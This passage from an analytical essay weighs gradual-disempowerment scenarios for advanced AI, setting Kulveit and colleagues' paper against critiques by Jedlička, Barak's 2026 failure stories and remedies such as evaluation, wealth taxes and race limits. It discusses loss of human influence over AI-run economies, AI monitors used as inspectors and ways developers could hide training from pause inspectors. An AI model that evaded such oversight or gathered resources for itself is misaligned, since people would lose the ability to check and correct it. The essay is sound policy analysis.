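The argument rests mainly on claims about dependence. States paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers, and gave citizens a say partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states with those that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI firms could be in the same position. Soldiers and police officers have also limited rulers because they can refuse orders. An obedient AI soldier won't refuse, so in this respect obedience makes the problem worse.

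In the terms used here, people would lose both their wages and part of the inflow, f, that they get from states, whether or not they were patient. The paper's one mechanism that looks like impatience is that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. But a patient student has more reason than an impatient one to avoid long training that will soon be worthless.

If the claims about income and dependence were the only ones that held, the economy would serve whoever owned its capital, and ownership would matter more than any feature of the AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep benefiting through shares, redistribution or a basic income. They call this milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people are well off but have less and less say. They expect AI systems to command a growing share of resources, and mention that some might effectively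 own themselves. If all AI is obedient, however, some people still control those resources, so the conclusion changes from humanity losing influence to most people losing influence to a few. That may not be much better for the accountant, but it calls for different remedies.

If the claim about rewards were the only one that held, people would keep their incomes and votes, but firms and politicians would become much better at earning clicks and winning approval. Kulveit and colleagues describe media that test many versions of a message on an audience and keep the most addictive. People with money could pay for something better if they could tell the difference, which is again the problem of measurability.

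They also predict that those who resist the pressure to use less human labour will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is a competitive-drift argument, and the outcome depends on the size of the disadvantage, which they don't estimate. If two equal firms compete and human oversight costs one of them 1 percentage point of return a year, its share of their joint resources falls from 50 to 45 per cent in twenty years. If it costs 10 points, the share falls to 12 per cent. An owner who insists on oversight for its own sake is like Ben with his festival. Carlsmith reads the paper roughly this way, as a worry about competitive disadvantages that would remain after engineers had solved technical alignment. That reading fits the owner better than the accountant, whose values don't put her at a disadvantage.

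*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a simpler version of the story. Firms adopt capable AI widely, and people lose the jobs that paid enough to live on and can no longer afford basic needs. This version concerns only income, so the paper proposes managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. This version leaves out what would happen to people if the state fed them but no longer listened to them.

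In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more general criticism. He argues that gradual scenarios are still technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the main force and society as something it acts on. He objects that they include only feedback that reinforces the risk. In his view, a society would not move toward catastrophe without serious opposition, and people would react to what they expected AI to do, as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money when they expect it to fail. He thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from such reactions, before the most advanced AI arrives.

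Jedlička overstates how much the paper leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that firms would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. They also explain how countermeasures could backfire. But they give far more space to how resistance could fail than to how it could succeed, and Jedlička is right that this makes the outcome look more certain than it is. Timing may decide whether resistance succeeds, because workers have leverage if they strike while firms still need them, and voters can act while the state still depends on their taxes. If people act on what they expect, some of the opposition will come before they lose that leverage.

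### Failure scenarios from 2026

Barak's essay, which imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly, contains several stories that the three properties sort quite differently:

- In the "permanent underclass" story, human labour loses its value and a small group owns nearly everything. This relies on accumulation. Barak thinks it couldn't last in a democracy, because widespread economic pain would force the government to respond, so his optimism relies on voters as outside allocators.
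- In another story, a government uses AI to escape its legal limits. He imagines a data centre full of AI tax officials who will never leak documents, resign or report abuses when asked to pursue the government's opponents. The danger here is obedience, and it requires no difference between principals in patience, measurability or spending.
- A third story is about rivalry between countries. Barak notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and argues that economic and industrial strength won America's great conflicts. This is selection through growth, with survival at stake if the rivalry turns into war.
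- Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", in which many smaller troubles combine.

Barak's example of a hot mess begins with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows the building of data centres, and companies reserve scarce computing power for the clients who pay most. After a terrorist attack involving AI, the US government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Barak compares this to the outbreak of the First World War. The conflict results from fear and a lead that won't last, and doesn't require anyone to be impatient or chase a metric. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, but selection among principals would explain little of it.

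### Remedies and what each leaves untouched

*Better evaluation* helps principals whose work outsiders can't easily judge. If donors could find out which lectures made people wiser, they could support the foundation as they do the clinic. AI may help. Barak argues that an AI monitor could be given access to far more secret documents than any human inspector, because people can erase its memory afterwards, and that nobody can hide wrongdoing from it by burying it in paperwork. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of large companies' main decisions they make.

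But evaluation doesn't reduce spending. The clinic can already count its patients perfectly, and it still loses share when it has to fund itself from its own returns. A government could measure the accountant's lost income exactly without replacing any of it. And once people use a measure to distribute money or power, somebody will have a reason to manipulate it.

*Reserves and protected long-term funds* help patient principals get through a crisis and keep their money when clients panic. A charter that an AI trustee follows faithfully could also stop later trustees from changing the goal, but the trustees would still need a way to tell whether they are achieving it. Reserves do little for the clinic, which would have to turn patients away to build one. The accountant has too little to put into a long-term fund, and such a fund needs a state that respects its property, even after the state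 stops needing its citizens' taxes.

*Taxes on accumulation* slow down principals who spend nothing, and the revenue supports those who must spend every year. If a state divides the revenue equally, it can keep savers from eventually owning nearly everything, as it did with Clara and David, and it gives the accountant an income. Barak points out that rapid growth would make generous support affordable. The hospital saver pays as well as Anna, because a wealth tax applies whatever the wealth is for. Owners may also move their capital abroad, as Trammell expects.

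Kulveit and colleagues also argue that if people live mainly on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them and they lose some of their power over it. Giving people shares instead of yearly payments would reduce this dependence, although a government could still confiscate the shares, and people who sold them would become dependent again. Taxes also do nothing for goals that are hard to measure. They can even hurt the foundation by moving money from owners to voters, since it could live on its own returns but may not be able to convince a parliament to fund it.

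*Agreed limits on races* help where every party would prefer a slower contest but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. If all firms had to keep human oversight, a careful firm would not be at a disadvantage for keeping it. But the parties can enforce only limits they can check, so a limit is likely to cover something countable, such as computing power, while the race continues in whatever is harder to count. Barak gives several examples in discussing a pause in AI development. Companies barred from training new models but still allowed to sell old ones might fight harder for customers before the pause ended. Countries might do as much research as possible just below the agreed threshold. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and developers could disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

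Limits also don't bind a rival who refuses to sign, and a rival with Carlsmith's locust-like values would have no reason to sign. Limits don't change who owns what, either. Barak warns that a pause could entrench the leading AI companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons.
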